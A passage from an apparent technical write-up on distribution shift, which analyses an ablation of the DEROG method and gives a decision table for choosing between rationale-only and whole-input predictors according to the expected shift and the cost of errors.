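Both variables matter to the trained system, but the drops in score overstate how much useful information they hold. ERM has neither variable, yet it beats both partly disabled versions on three of the four datasets, so the noise itself must cause some of the drop. Leaving a variable out would be a cleaner comparison. On the size data, the training procedure matters about as much as the variables do. Training all the parts at once instead of alternately lowered the score there from 80.7% to 61.6%, though the full method's scores varied widely between runs.

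The ablation does not measure the value of the remainder, because DEROG computes its environment variable from the whole graph, including the rationale. A variable computed from one graph contains no information that the graph lacks, so it helps only with shifts that leave recognisable marks on each input. Two beer reviews with the same words will get the same prediction, even if they come from environments where verdicts mean opposite things. Stable Feature Boosting can tell such environments apart because it uses many new inputs together.

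### Choosing by expected shift and cost of failure

The choice depends partly on whether the new environments will bring unfamiliar inputs or change what familiar features indicate about the label. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls these diversity shift and correlation shift. Correlation shift is the main reason to leave out the remainder. Held-out environments provide estimates of g and h for the break-even formula, but estimating the share of bad environments usually requires knowing how the remainder became linked to the label.

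| Expected change | Errors are cheap or soon noticed | Errors are costly or hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs, while the remainder's link to the label has held in every environment tested | Use the whole input | Use the whole input, after checking patient groups or other subsets separately |
| The link weakens but probably stays above the break-even point | Use the whole input and retrain regularly | Use the rationale alone, unless the chance of a bad environment is below the cost-weighted threshold |
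| The link may reverse, the label produces the remainder, and unlabelled data from the new environment are available | Readjust the remainder without labels | Readjust it, then confirm the result on a small labelled sample before use |
| A known cue will vanish or reverse, like the chest tube | Delete the cue and keep the rest | Delete the cue and test on cases that never had it |
| Nobody can say what will change, or an adversary controls the remainder | Use the rationale alone, or the whole input with close monitoring | Use the rationale alone |
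| The rationale's own relation to the label changes | Collect new labels and retrain | Use neither predictor until new labels show which one works |
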